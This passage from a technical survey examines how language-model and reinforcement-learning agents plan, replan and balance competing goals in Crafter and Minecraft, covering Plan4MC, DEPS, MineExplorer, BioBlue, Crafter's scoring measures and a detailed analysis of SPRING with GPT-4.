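| Search, once at the start | 18% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| ChatGPT plans and replans | 26% | 7% | 3% | 25% |

All three planners used the same trained skills. Without replanning, one failed skill ended the attempt, and the agent completed no mining tasks. ChatGPT came fairly close to the search program on the tasks with animals and monsters, most of which need fewer than ten steps, but fell far behind on the longer mining tasks. That result is for a 2023 model, and stronger models may make fewer planning mistakes.

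Even the best version failed in most games, often because it couldn't find what it needed. On the three tasks that Yuan and colleagues examined closely, success dropped most where the agent had to find logs or cobblestone. They had trained a separate exploring skill because an agent moving at random travelled only about five blocks in 500 steps, while trees on open plains are usually more than 20 blocks away. Without this skill, success at cutting trees fell from 42% to 19%.

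### How often to replan

Plan4MC can search its graph after every skill because the search takes almost no computing time and gives the same answer in the same situation. A language model takes longer to plan, and its plans can change from one step to the next. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such a model should make a new plan.

Paglieri and colleagues first ran the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B on 100 games of Crafter for each setting. In one setting it never wrote a plan, and in the others it wrote a new plan at a fixed interval, such as every step, every second step, or every fourth. It did best at intermediate intervals. Planning at every step produced the most text and gave worse results than planning less often. In a second test, a maze-like search task, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most, which fits their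 explanation that constant replanning makes an agent waver between subgoals. The same pattern appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a set of text games.

The best interval between plans presumably depends on what is happening, since a plan made before a zombie appears may be useless afterwards. Paglieri and colleagues tried telling the model to plan only when necessary, but it usually planned either at every step or not at all. They therefore took a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and first trained it to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then trained it on Crafter by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for the length of its plans. At each step, the model could write a new plan before acting or just act.

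The imitation stage was essential. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse when it was free to plan than when it never planned. With both stages, the model that could plan did better than one trained the same way on actions alone. It also outscored the untrained larger model, with a scaled reward of 0.387 against 0.379, while writing 85% less text. The reduction in text is more important than the tiny difference in reward.

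Planning remained a weakness after training. Another language model judged that the agent had completed 20% of its plans and had sensibly abandoned another 41% as circumstances changed. The agent never collected a diamond on its own, but it did when people wrote its plans, with instructions such as fighting a skeleton to the east and then collecting the iron ore. It could therefore carry out every step of the chain, but it did not choose good subgoals at the right moments. Paglieri and colleagues present the human-guided games as examples and give no success rate for them.

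### When the prerequisites are hidden

GITM and Plan4MC both start from a list of recipes, but *MineExplorer* requires the agent to work out the prerequisites itself. Ju and colleagues began with 3,382 short Minecraft tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 remove those that depend on peculiar rules of the game, such as crafting recipes that nobody could guess. This left 1,497 tasks that a person could reason out from everyday experience.

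Several copies of the model, each with its own job, then combined these into larger tasks. One chose compatible tasks and wrote the instruction, another built the scene in Minecraft, and others wrote the automatic checks and looked for mistakes. Each combination contains one to four tasks, and each task counts as a hop. Walking to something already in view does not count as a step left unstated in the instruction. People then reviewed the 1,039 results and kept 813, of which 260 had one hop and 553 had two to four.

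Ju and colleagues also gave each task a difficulty score based on its dependency graph. They list 14 abilities that a task may require: five of perception, three of reasoning and six of action. For every subgoal, they count how many times each ability occurs in that subgoal and in everything that must come before it. The score is the root mean square of all these counts, which is the square root of the average of their squares. An early subgoal therefore counts again for every later subgoal that depends on it. If two subgoals each need the same seven abilities, the score is about 0.71 when they are independent and 1.12 when one depends on the other. With four such subgoals in a chain, it is 1.94. The score measures the depth of the dependencies and ignores the number of actions. The models' success rates fell steadily as the score rose.

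Each agent saw the game as images, kept the 20 most recent ones as its memory, and had 1,800 steps, or three minutes of play. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 18 models, fell from 77.7% with one hop to 32.7% with two, 20.7% with three and 12.3% with four.

Compounding errors give a rough estimate of how much of this drop to expect. If Opus succeeded on each hop 77.7% of the time, independently, and never repaired a mistake, it would complete 60% of the two-hop tasks, 47% of the three-hop tasks and 36% of the four-hop tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks of each length, the average is about 50%, roughly twice the 23.9% it achieved.

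The comparison is only rough. The pieces of the longer tasks are not the one-hop tasks themselves, so they may be harder. Agents can sometimes repair a mistake, and failures can cluster, either of which would raise the true rate above the prediction. Human reviewers also rejected about a third of the four-hop tasks but only a ninth of the one-hop tasks, so the remaining sets may differ in other ways. Time pressure probably explains little, because Opus averaged only 107 steps on the multi-hop tasks it completed.

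Opus completed 32.7% of the two-hop tasks and reached 56.7% of their milestones on average. If completing a task means reaching both milestones, it reached exactly one in about 48% of the tasks and neither in about 19%. It therefore reached at least one in about 81% of them, close to its one-hop success rate, but in most of those tasks it missed the other. The success rate drops most steeply between one hop and two, where hidden prerequisites first appear, and each further hop cuts it by a smaller proportion.

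When people reviewed the milestones Opus had missed, they found that navigation was the most common cause, while pursuing the wrong goal accounted for only about 10%. Similarly, Plan4MC's success dropped most when it had to find things. Ju and colleagues conclude that models are better at perceiving the world than at reasoning about it, because milestones that call for reasoning had lower success rates. But those milestones can also fail when the agent gets lost, so the human review is more direct evidence of the cause.

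Memory also affected how many tasks Opus completed. It finished 23% of all the tasks with only the latest image and 41% with the last 20. With 50 images it finished 38%, possibly because old images distracted it from the current scene.

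## How does an agent choose among several goals at once?

A dependency graph shows which steps must come first, but at most points in a game several steps are possible. It also leaves out needs such as food and safety, which a player must keep meeting throughout the game. An agent therefore needs a way to rank goals that have no fixed order.

### Four relations between goals

Suppose a Crafter player is at step 150 and the light is fading. The night is darkest around step 210. The player's health is full, but its food is down to two points out of nine. It carries a stone pickaxe, one piece of wood, one coal and six stones. It can see a piece of iron four steps to the east. A cow is 15 steps to the west, and the player's table is ten steps beyond the cow.

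| Relation | In this situation | Cost of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite: one goal makes another possible | The player needs the iron to make an iron pickaxe | Walking to the table without the iron adds 50 steps |
| Parallel: neither goal depends on the other | The player can mine the iron and eat the cow in either order | Eating first adds 30 steps |
| Competing: both goals use the same time or materials | An iron pickaxe and an iron sword each use one wood, and the player has one | After making the sword, the player needs more wood, coal and iron before it can mine a diamond |
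| Maintenance: a condition to keep up throughout | The player needs food, and protection during the night | A zombie takes seven health points from a sleeping player |

If the player mines the iron first, it walks 4 steps east and then 29 west to the table, passing the cow on the way, for a total of 33. If it eats first, it walks 15 steps west to the cow, 19 east to the iron and 29 west to the table, for a total of 63, and would reach the table in the darkest part of the night.

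The low food level is less urgent than it looks. Two points of food last for up to 52 steps, and after that a player with full health loses one health point every 16 steps, so it would take nearly 200 steps to starve. However, health stops recovering once food reaches zero. If a zombie then attacked the player in its sleep, the player would have at most two health points left and could not recover any until it ate.

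Two goals can have more than one of these relations. Mining the iron and eating the cow are parallel, but they also compete for the remaining daylight. The player also needs stones both for the furnace, which uses four, and to wall itself in for the night. It can mine the wall again in the morning but cannot get back the stones in the furnace.

An agent can find a goal's prerequisites from the recipes alone and order most parallel goals by distance alone. To choose between the sword and the pickaxe, it has to know how useful each will be later, and to manage its food, it has to know how fast its food level falls.

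### DEPS: choosing the nearest goal

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, built a Minecraft agent called DEPS that deals with prerequisites and distances. It works as follows:

1. **Plan.** Codex, an OpenAI language model for writing code, writes the plan as a short program. Each line names a subgoal with its materials and tool. The plan for a wooden axe starts with mining three logs and turning them into 12 planks.
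2. **Select.** If several subgoals are possible now, a small neural network estimates how many steps each would take from the player's current position. The agent favors the one with the lowest estimate.
3. **Act.** A controller, which is another neural network, carries out the subgoal from screen images with mouse and keyboard actions.
4. **Describe.** If the controller fails, software writes a short summary of the situation, such as what the player is carrying and what kind of landscape it is in.
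5. **Explain.** The language model reads the summary and works out what went wrong, for example that the subgoal needed a stone pickaxe. It then writes a new plan.

The selector learned to estimate the number of steps left until each goal from recordings of play in which that number was known. It chooses goal g with probability exp(−μ(g)) divided by the sum of exp(−μ) over all the goals that are possible now, where μ(g) is its estimate for g.

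When subgoals are alternatives, the agent needs only one of them, so the selector picks one. Oak and acacia logs both provide wood, but in a savanna the selector chooses acacia because no oaks grow there. When subgoals are parallel, such as coal and iron ore, the agent needs them all, and the selector only decides which comes first. Wang and colleagues preferred ranking subgoals by estimated time to using a model that matches pictures with words, because such a model might favor an oak directly ahead even if there were a canyon in between.

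"Describe, Explain, Plan and Select" tested its agent, DEPS, on 71 Minecraft tasks in eight groups, with 30 attempts at each task. The player started with only an axe and had between 3,000 and 12,000 steps, or 2.5 to 10 minutes. The paper compared DEPS with five other ways of planning with a language model, all using the same controller. The best of these on average was Code as Policies, in which the model also writes its plan as a program.

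| Group (example) | Code as Policies | DEPS without selector | DEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic items (wooden door) | 60.1% | 75.7% | 79.8% |
| Simple tools (stone pickaxe) | 60.1% | 66.1% | 79.5% |
| Hunting and food (cooked beef) | 8.7% | 45.7% | 62.4% |
| Digging down (coal) | 20.3% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| Equipment (leather helmet) | 2.8% | 15.9% | 29.2% |
| Complex tools (shears and bucket) | 0.6% | 5.7% | 13.8% |
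| Iron items (iron sword) | 0.6% | 4.6% | 12.6% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Average | 25.8% | 39.4% | 48.6% |

The selector raised the average success rate by about nine percentage points. It mattered little for basic items, which involve few choices, but nearly tripled success on iron items. Revising the plan also mattered. An agent that never revised the model's first plan succeeded on 28.6% of basic items and 0.6% of iron items, compared with 79.8% and 12.6% for full DEPS.

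Much of the remaining failure came from the controller. In a text-only version of Minecraft that keeps just the recipes and mining rules, DEPS completed 70% of the iron tasks and 50% of the diamond attempts. The planner was therefore much better than the 0.6% diamond result suggests, although it still failed half of the diamond attempts when it didn't have to move or aim.

Wang and colleagues also tested the selector on its own. They gave the agent two, three or four goals with the same prerequisites, such as different animals or materials, and compared several ways of ordering them. The selector improved success over a fixed order by 22.3% with two goals, 29.2% with three and 32.6% with four. The improvement probably grows with the number of goals because two goals have only two possible orders while four have 24, so a fixed order is less likely to be a good one. The selector also beat two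 picture-matching models, and its advantage was larger when time was short.

Going to the nearest goal first is not always the quickest way to reach them all. Suppose an agent needs coal 4 steps to the east, a sheep 5 steps to the west and a tree 15 steps to the east. The nearest-first order is coal, sheep, tree, which takes 4 + 9 + 20 = 33 steps. Starting with the sheep takes 5 + 20 = 25 steps, because the agent passes the coal on the way to the tree.

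The selector's estimates also don't account for what happens to the goals it postpones. In the Crafter situation it would correctly choose the iron, but it would do the same if the player were about to starve. It also could not choose sensibly between the iron sword and the iron pickaxe, because each takes a single action at the table. In DEPS, judgements like these have to come from the language model's plan.

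Park and colleagues adapted the DEPS planner to Crafter without its selector. They used the openly available model Qwen3.5-27B to write the plans, and a controller they had trained to follow short instructions to carry them out. The agent played 100 games for each goal, with 300 steps to make an iron tool and 500 to get a diamond. It succeeded in 22% of games for the iron pickaxe, 41% for the iron sword and 7% for the diamond.

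With a language model writing the plans, the agent made the pickaxe in 22% of games and the sword in 41%. The two tools have the same recipe, so the gap probably comes from the plans. When hand-written planning rules replaced the language model, the same controller made the pickaxe in 44% of games and the sword in 46%. Park and colleagues found that the language model sometimes wrote plans that suited Minecraft but misused tables and furnaces in Crafter, where the player cannot pick them up again.

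DEPS always works towards a goal that a person has set. SPRING instead asks GPT-4 what to prioritize as it plays. Voyager, a Minecraft agent also from 2023, chooses its own next task.

### How scoring sets the balance

How much time a player should spend on food, shelter or iron depends on what counts as playing well. Researchers use three main measures in Crafter, which can rank the same agents differently.

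An agent's reward for an episode is one point for each new achievement, minus 0.1 for each health point it loses, plus 0.1 for each one it recovers. Health starts at its maximum of nine, so changes in health can lower the total by at most 0.9, and rounding the total up to a whole number gives the number of achievements.

The progress measure is the share of the 22 achievements that the agent unlocks in an episode, averaged over episodes, and it ignores health.

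Hafner based the score on each achievement's success rate, the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once:

S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_i)) − 1

Here N is 22 and s_i is the success rate of achievement i in percent. The formula adds one to each rate to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, averages the logarithms, and converts the result back to a percentage.

An agent that unlocks the same 11 of Crafter's 22 achievements in every game, and never the others, averages 11 achievements per game. So does an agent with a 50% success rate on all 22. Their Crafter scores differ because the score is computed from the average of ln(1 + success rate in percent) over all achievements. For the first agent, half of the logarithms are ln(101), or about 4.62, and the other half are zero, so the average is 2.31 and the score is exp(2.31) − 1, or about 9%. For the second agent, every logarithm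 is ln(51), so the score is exactly 50%.

| Player | Achievements per game | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same 11 achievements | 11 | 50% | 9% |
| Each of the 22 in half of the games | 11 | 50% | 50% |
| Hafner's human experts | 13.9 | 63% | 50.5% |

The first two figures for the human experts come from adding up their success rates. Their published reward of 14.3 is slightly higher than 13.9, although by the game's rules it should be slightly lower. Some papers, including that of Park and colleagues, report the reward as a percentage of 22, which gives 65% for the same players. A percentage for Crafter is therefore hard to interpret unless the measure is clear.

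The logarithm makes rare achievements count for much more than common ones. Getting a diamond in 1% of games instead of never multiplies 1 + S by about 1.032, while collecting wood in 95% of games instead of 90% multiplies it by about 1.002. Hafner intended this, but it makes the score sensitive to luck in small tests. If an agent plays only ten games, a single diamond raises its diamond success rate from 0 to 10% and increases 1 + S by about 11%.

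The score also does not show whether an agent can pursue many goals in the same game. An agent would score 50% if it unlocked all 22 achievements in half of its games and none in the rest, and also if it unlocked a different 11 in every game. Even the human experts unlocked all 22 achievements in only 5 of their 100 games.

In Hafner's results, the ranking of two standard reinforcement learning methods depends on the measure. Rainbow earned a higher average reward than PPO (5.0 against 4.2), but PPO had the higher score (4.6% against 4.3%). Rainbow ate cows and defeated zombies more often, while PPO more often reached stone and coal. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are what one would expect from the formula.

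For an agent that learns from the reward, the point values determine how it balances achievements and survival. Eating a cow earns a point only the first time, and later meals matter only because they protect the player's health and keep it alive to unlock more. A player that dies from full health loses 0.9 points, less than the one point it gets for an achievement. Park and colleagues found that an agent trained on this reward ended its games early once it could unlock nothing more. When they subtracted ten points for dying, the agent lived longer and scored higher because it had time for slow achievements, such as finding a diamond or waiting for a plant to ripen.

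Park and colleagues trained another agent to gather materials by giving it 0.1 points for each item it added to its inventory. They also subtracted 0.1 points for each item it placed, because otherwise the agent could have gained points by repeatedly placing and mining the same stone.

Survival took up much of these agents' time. In the 20,000 games Park and colleagues recorded, the agents slept for about 23% of steps and did nothing in another 27%, sometimes while sheltering from monsters. They also learned habits that earn no points directly, such as building a shelter on the water before sleeping. After 50 million training steps, one of Hafner's agents sometimes planted many saplings and defended them, which gave it a steady supply of food.

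A language model that has not been trained on Crafter has not learned from the game's reward, so its priorities come from its prompt and from what it learned elsewhere. Wu and colleagues list balancing crafting with survival among the things a model must do to succeed at Crafter, but they report only one overall figure for the game, which does not show how well the models balanced the two.

*Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) offers a way to test how well an agent chooses goals separately from how well it carries them out. It first gives the agent an explicit instruction for each of the 22 achievements, with ten attempts at each, and counts how many the agent has learned. It then measures the agent's average progress over 20 games with no instructions. An agent that does well with instructions but badly without them can carry out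 the achievements but does not choose well among them.

### Can language models keep several quantities in balance?

Crafter mixes the problem of balancing needs with walking, searching and fighting. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests only the balancing. It gave four tests to two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each test. At every step, the model received the current quantities as text and replied with numbers. The earlier steps and their rewards stayed in the prompt, so the model could see the effect of its choices.

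In one test, the model had to keep two quantities each close to its target. They drifted up or down at random, and the model decided how much of each to consume. Food was unlimited and the quantities did not affect each other, so the model could correct both at every step. It would have been enough to consume the missing amount of anything below its target and none of anything above it.

Both models were generally good at this with one quantity but often failed with two. They usually started well, then consumed far too much of one quantity. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini was almost 300 units above the target for the second quantity when it began to consume 10 units at a time, then 15, 20 and 25. By the last steps it was consuming 325 at once, and it finished 10,978 units above the target. In two other runs it finished 227 and 131 units above.

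Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe these failures as maximizing one goal and neglecting the other. The examples they print from GPT-4o mini show the maximizing more clearly than the neglect, since the other quantity stayed within 12 units of its target throughout.

Another test showed clearer neglect of one goal. The model could harvest up to ten units per step, divided between two goals, and each additional unit for a goal earned less than the one before, so the best strategy was to keep the totals about equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, shifted gradually towards the first goal, and from step 11 gave it all ten units. It finished with 1,076 units for that goal and 154 for the other. Adding a sentence to the prompt that recommended balance helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still put everything into one goal in at least one run.

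The failures began long before the history filled the models' context windows, so forgetting is an unlikely cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, among other explanations, that a model may start to continue the pattern of its own recent answers instead of responding to the current numbers. This would fit the steady rise from 10 to 325, but they did not test it.

The evidence is thin because Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples but not the share of runs that failed, and both models they tested are far weaker than those of 2026. The mistakes would also have different effects in Crafter, where food and water cannot rise above nine. A player that kept drinking at a lake would waste time while its food ran down, but the extra water would not hurt it.

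*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes a test closer to Crafter. In its small grid worlds, an agent walks to food and water and loses points for having too little or too much of either, and eating does not make up for thirst. Some versions add gold and silver to collect, or predators that wander around the map. Because each need is scored separately, the results would show which one an agent neglected, which Crafter's overall measures hide. However, this is a test design, not evidence about how language models behave.

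Business simulations give more recent evidence on competing goals, though they also test many other skills. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a model runs a company's finances and has to divide a limited number of actions among tasks such as raising money and closing the accounts. Only 16% of the runs lasted to the end, and 5 of the 11 models failed every time. Two people reached the end, with nearly twice the result of the best model, Qwen3.5-9B. This small model survived 80% of its runs, so success here does not depend only on a model's general ability.

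Stronger models did better in *OutfitterBench* (2026), in which an agent divides limited resources among competing uses over a simulated season. Seven models each played in two worlds, and 10 of the 14 runs made a profit. A fixed rule made an average of about 1,120 yuan and beat four of the models in both worlds, including Claude Opus, which averaged 636. The best model, Sol, made about 2,557 and beat the rule both times. Each model had only two runs, so the order of the others could easily change, but the results show that at least one current model can manage competing uses better than a fixed rule.

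## How does SPRING play Crafter, and what did it show?

In 2023, Wu and colleagues reported that their agent SPRING played Crafter better than the best reinforcement learning agents of the time, without any training on the game. Before play begins, SPRING uses a language model to condense Hafner's paper about Crafter into a set of rules. During play, GPT-4 answers the same nine questions at every step, and its last answer becomes the player's action.

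### Reading the paper

SPRING starts from the paper's LaTeX source, the text file with typesetting commands that produces the finished pages. The file was too long for most language models of 2023 to read at once, so the software splits it into paragraphs and processes them as follows:

1. **Filter.** The model answers two yes-or-no questions about each paragraph: would it help a player succeed, and does it describe the game's mechanics or strategies? The software keeps the paragraph if either answer is yes.
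2. **Extract.** From each remaining paragraph, the model makes four lists: helpful information, objects to use or avoid, the game's objectives with their requirements, and the possible actions with their requirements.
3. **Merge.** The model combines the lists from different paragraphs and removes duplicates.
4. **Join.** The software puts the four merged lists into one text, which GPT-4 receives with every question during play.

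At least when Wu and colleagues compared several language models, the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 wrote this text.

*AgentKit*, a later project by seven of the eight people behind SPRING, prints a version of the rules. This version lists the requirements of all 22 achievements and 17 actions, and gives suggestions such as digging tunnels to hide from monsters. It also contains mistakes, such as the claim that health recovers regardless of food and water.

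### Turning the screen into text

SPRING turns Crafter's screen into text with a hand-built program called a descriptor. Crafter draws every cell from a fixed set of small pictures, so the descriptor can compare each cell with all of them and keep the best match. It reads the player's levels and inventory from the bottom of the screen in the same way.

The description names what the player is facing and the closest object of each kind, with its distance and direction. If three trees are in view, GPT-4 learns about only one. Wu and colleagues also turned off object recognition at night, when the picture is too dark and noisy for reliable matches. GPT-4 therefore probably had to get through the most dangerous part of the game without knowing what was around the player.

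### Nine linked questions

The nine questions form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each question to any question that needs its answer. For example, GPT-4 lists five possible actions in the seventh question and checks in the eighth whether the player can carry them out, so an arrow runs from the seventh to the eighth. The prompt for each question contains the rules, the descriptions of the last two screens and the answers to only those questions with arrows leading to it.

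Wu and colleagues published part of a game along with all of GPT-4's answers. At step 197, the player faces a zombie to the east. A cow is two steps to the south-west and the player's table is four steps to the south-east. No water is in view. The player has seven points of health, two of food, one of water and seven of energy. It carries one wood, two coal, one iron, a wood pickaxe and a stone pickaxe.

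| Question, shortened | GPT-4's answer at step 197, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1. What objects are in view, and what does each provide and require? | Seven objects, including a cow for food and a tree for wood, which it thinks requires an axe |
| 2. What was the last action? | "Do" |
| 3. Does the player meet the requirements for each object? | Yes, except for the tree, because it has no axe |
| 4. Did the last action succeed? | Unclear, because nothing visible changed |
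| 5. What are the top three subtasks, with priorities out of 5? | Defeat the zombie (5), eat the cow (4), find water (3) |
| 6. What does the top subtask require, and what comes first? | Use the wood pickaxe as a weapon, face the zombie and attack |
| 7. What are the top five actions? | Attack the zombie, move south towards the cow, attack the cow, drink, sleep |
| 8. Does the player meet the requirements for each action? | Yes for attacking the zombie and sleeping; no for drinking; not yet for the cow; unknown for moving south |
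| 9. What is the best action the player can carry out now? | "Do", to attack the zombie |

The software searches the last answer for the name of one of the 17 actions, finds "Do", and sends it to the game. It also sends "Do" if it finds no name.

Attacking the zombie was a reasonable choice, even though two of the supporting answers were wrong. Crafter has no axes, and a pickaxe does not strengthen the player's attacks. The player's food and water are about what they would be if it had not eaten or drunk since the start, which suggests poorer choices earlier in the game. By this point GPT-4 had made good progress along the tech tree, having collected iron, but it had neglected two maintenance goals until they were nearly emergencies.

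At the next step, the zombie had moved two steps away, and GPT-4 made water its top priority. It moved the player west to look for some. One step later, the player's water level was zero and the cow was still only two steps to the south-west. Eating it would have taken little time, but GPT-4 again put water first. Its final answer was to move, and it named all four directions, but the only complete action name was "Move East", so the player went back to where it had just been.

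GPT-4's prompt only describes the last two screens, so if the player had passed a lake 50 steps earlier, GPT-4 would have had no record of it.

The same record shows that GPT-4 sometimes failed to notice its own mistakes. At step 6, it tried to place a table with only one piece of wood. The next screen showed no table and still one piece of wood, but GPT-4 concluded that the action had worked and used up the wood. It then tried to make a pickaxe without a table and wrongly concluded that this had worked too. GPT-4 missed both mistakes even though the fourth question was meant to catch them.

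### Results

Wu and colleagues ran SPRING in five independent trials and compared it with published results for other players. DreamerV3, the strongest reinforcement learning agent in their comparison, learns a model of how the game responds to actions and uses it to practise. The figures after the ± signs show how much the results varied.

| Player | Score | Reward | Training steps in Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
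| Human experts | 50.5 ± 6.8% | 14.3 ± 2.3 | several hours of practice |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 27.3 ± 1.2% | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 ± 1.6% | 11.7 ± 1.9 | 1 million |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0 ± 1.2% | 9.0 ± 1.7 | 1 million |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 ± 1.3 | 0 |

SPRING and DreamerV3 earned about the same average reward. SPRING's was 0.6 points higher, which is less than the variation in either agent's results. SPRING's score was almost 13 percentage points higher, many times the variation, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

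Part of the gap in score may come from how reinforcement learning agents are scored. Under Hafner's rules, the score covers every episode in the million training steps, including the early ones in which the agent has learned almost nothing, while the reward covers only the last 100,000 steps. If DreamerV3's figures follow these rules, its score includes those early episodes, whereas SPRING started every game with the game's rules in its prompt. The reward is therefore a fairer comparison of the finished agents.

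SPRING also unlocked a broad range of achievements. It ate a cow and drank water in every trial, and it ate a ripe plant, made stone tools and collected iron more than ten times as often as the reinforcement learning agents. Because the score gives more weight to rare achievements, this breadth raised the score much more than the reward.

Wu and colleagues count seven levels in the tech tree, and SPRING reached the sixth. It probably made an iron tool at least once, but it never collected a diamond. Its games typically lasted about 300 steps, and the longest lasted about 500. That is far below the step limit, so SPRING's player died in every game unless the researchers stopped the games early. Park and colleagues' trained agent typically needed more than twice as long to reach a diamond, so SPRING's games usually ended before the player had time to find one.

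### Which parts of SPRING mattered?

Wu and colleagues then removed or changed one part of SPRING at a time, again with five trials for each version.

| Version | Reward | Deepest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPRING | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 6 |
| One rule removed | 9.4 ± 1.8 | 4 |
| Only the list of actions and their requirements | 8.2 ± 0.2 | 4 |
| No rules | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1 |
| Two questions: think step by step, then choose | 7.3 ± 4.4 | 5 |
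| All nine questions, without the links | 4.3 ± 3.9 | 4 |
| Only the final question | 2.4 ± 1.3 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | 3.3 ± 2.9 | 2 |

The first three changes test how much SPRING depends on what it read. With only the list of actions and their requirements, SPRING earned two-thirds of the full reward. The remaining third came from the objectives and advice in the rest of the text.

Without any rules, SPRING did worse than an agent choosing at random. This result is hard to interpret because the rules contain the list of actions as well as facts about the game, and the seventh question tells GPT-4 to choose only from that list. Without the list, GPT-4 may not have known what the actions were called, in which case the software would have kept sending "Do". The test shows that SPRING needs the text, but not how well GPT-4 could play with only the action names and its general knowledge.

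To test the agent with one rule missing, Wu and colleagues deleted the two lines saying that a wood pickaxe requires a table. Eleven later achievements depend on that pickaxe. After failing to make it, the agent tried to make a wood sword, and eventually worked out by trial and error that it needed a table. The reward fell by 24%, largely because of the time this took. The agent could therefore fill a gap in its rules, at least when the game let it keep trying.

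The next three changes keep the full rules but alter how GPT-4 reasons. When GPT-4 had to name an action immediately, it scored barely higher than random play, so knowing the rules helped little unless GPT-4 also worked out what they implied for the current situation.

With all nine questions but no links, GPT-4 saw every earlier answer each time but often failed to use them. For example, it correctly answered that mining a stone requires a wood pickaxe, then chose an action that didn't take this into account. The full version has the same questions and earned almost three times the reward, so the gain came from showing GPT-4 less text at a time. The unlinked version averaged less reward than the version with two questions, but the results of both varied so much that five trials are too few to tell which is better.

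GPT-4 had the most freedom to organize its reasoning in the version with two questions. Its reward averaged 7.3 but varied widely between games. Wu and colleagues found that its reasoning changed from one step to the next, so it did not follow a plan reliably. The nine questions raised the average by five points and made the results much more consistent.

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 cut SPRING's reward by 73%. Wu and colleagues think GPT-3.5 was worse at following the detailed instructions in each question. They also tested other models with the simpler two-question prompt, and text-davinci-003 earned 4.5. Three models did worse than random play. Claude and Alpaca-30b, an openly available model, each earned 0.1, which is what a player gets for unlocking one achievement and then dying. Google's Bard earned −0.9 every time, which is what a player gets for dying without unlocking any.

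### Why did SPRING never place a stone?

Placing a stone is one of the 22 achievements, and it requires only a stone and an empty place to put it. SPRING collected stones but never placed one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to Hafner's paper, which does not describe placing stones as useful, and add that random exploration finds this achievement easily.

Neither point is well supported. Hafner's paper describes a trained agent that blocked arrows with stones and used them to close the entrance of its cave at night. The rules printed in *AgentKit* include blocking arrows with stones and list placing a stone as an achievement. Placing a stone through random actions is not easy, because the player first needs a wood pickaxe. In Hafner's tests, the random agent placed a stone in 0.0% of games, DreamerV2 in 29%, and human experts in 90%.

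Another possible reason is that SPRING asks GPT-4 what the player should do next, but its descriptions do not mention which achievements are still missing. Placing a stone rarely helps with the most urgent task, so GPT-4 had little reason to do it. The agent in *AgentKit* receives a list of the remaining achievements at every step, which gives it a reason to try things that are not immediately useful.

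If SPRING had placed a stone in every game and done everything else the same, its reward would have risen by one point and its score from 27.3% to about 34%.

### Had GPT-4 seen Crafter before?

Wu and colleagues write that Crafter was new to GPT-4 because the game came out after its training data ended. A model that had already learned the game would not need to read the rules, so the test would show less about its ability to use new information.

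OpenAI says GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, the same month Hafner's paper appeared. The dates therefore don't rule out that GPT-4 saw the paper or an earlier description of the game.

The poor result without rules is only weak evidence that GPT-4 did not already know Crafter, since it may also have been missing the names of the actions. Its mistakes are better evidence, because a model that knew Crafter well would be unlikely to make them. In the published game, GPT-4 expects cows to provide leather, zombies to drop rotten flesh and grass to drop seeds, which is true in Minecraft but not in Crafter. At step 2 it says that the player needs a wood pickaxe to collect wood, which would make the game impossible, and at step 3 it says that no tool is necessary.

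GPT-4 therefore plausibly had little or no knowledge of Crafter. But it had a great deal of knowledge about Minecraft, including the order of wood, stone and iron tools. SPRING's results show that GPT-4 could combine a short summary of the rules with knowledge of a very similar game. They are weaker evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar kind of game by reading about it.

### Limits of the comparison

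SPRING and DreamerV3 faced different tasks. DreamerV3 had to learn from small images what a tree looks like and discover every rule by trial and error. SPRING received exact distances from the descriptor and the requirements of every tool from the paper, but it never saw the reward, which DreamerV3 could learn from. The descriptor works because Crafter always draws the same object the same way. Wu and colleagues name the need for such a program as a main limitation of their method.

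People also supplied much of SPRING's planning method through the nine questions, which tell GPT-4 to look at its surroundings, check whether its last action worked, rank its goals and check their requirements before acting. Wu and colleagues found that the exact wording of the questions made little difference.

Hafner limited training to a million steps, a small amount for reinforcement learning, so that the benchmark would compare methods instead of computing power. When he trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, it learned to make stone tools and occasionally made iron ones. SPRING's count of zero training steps excludes the enormous amount of computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

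Less than a year after SPRING, *EnvGen* (2024) achieved a higher score, 32.2%, with a small reinforcement learning agent. It used a language model to design practice versions of Crafter and trained a network with four million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The method called the language model only four times in total, while SPRING made about 2,700 calls per game.

SPRING was expensive because it made nine calls per step. At about $0.06 per call, a game of 300 steps cost roughly $160 and one of 500 steps cost $270. The expense is probably one reason Wu and colleagues ran only five games. With so few games, getting a rare achievement once instead of never changes a score like SPRING's by about four percentage points.

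The result also depended on the version of GPT-4. *AgentKit* reports that SPRING's published code got a reward of 7.1 ± 3.4 and a score of 7.7% over three games with GPT-4-turbo, a newer and cheaper version. It suggests that GPT-4-turbo was worse at judging positions and followed the rules too consistently. When the rules left out a detail, such as the two pieces of wood needed for a table, the original GPT-4 varied its actions enough to get past the problem by luck, while GPT-4-turbo was more likely to get stuck.

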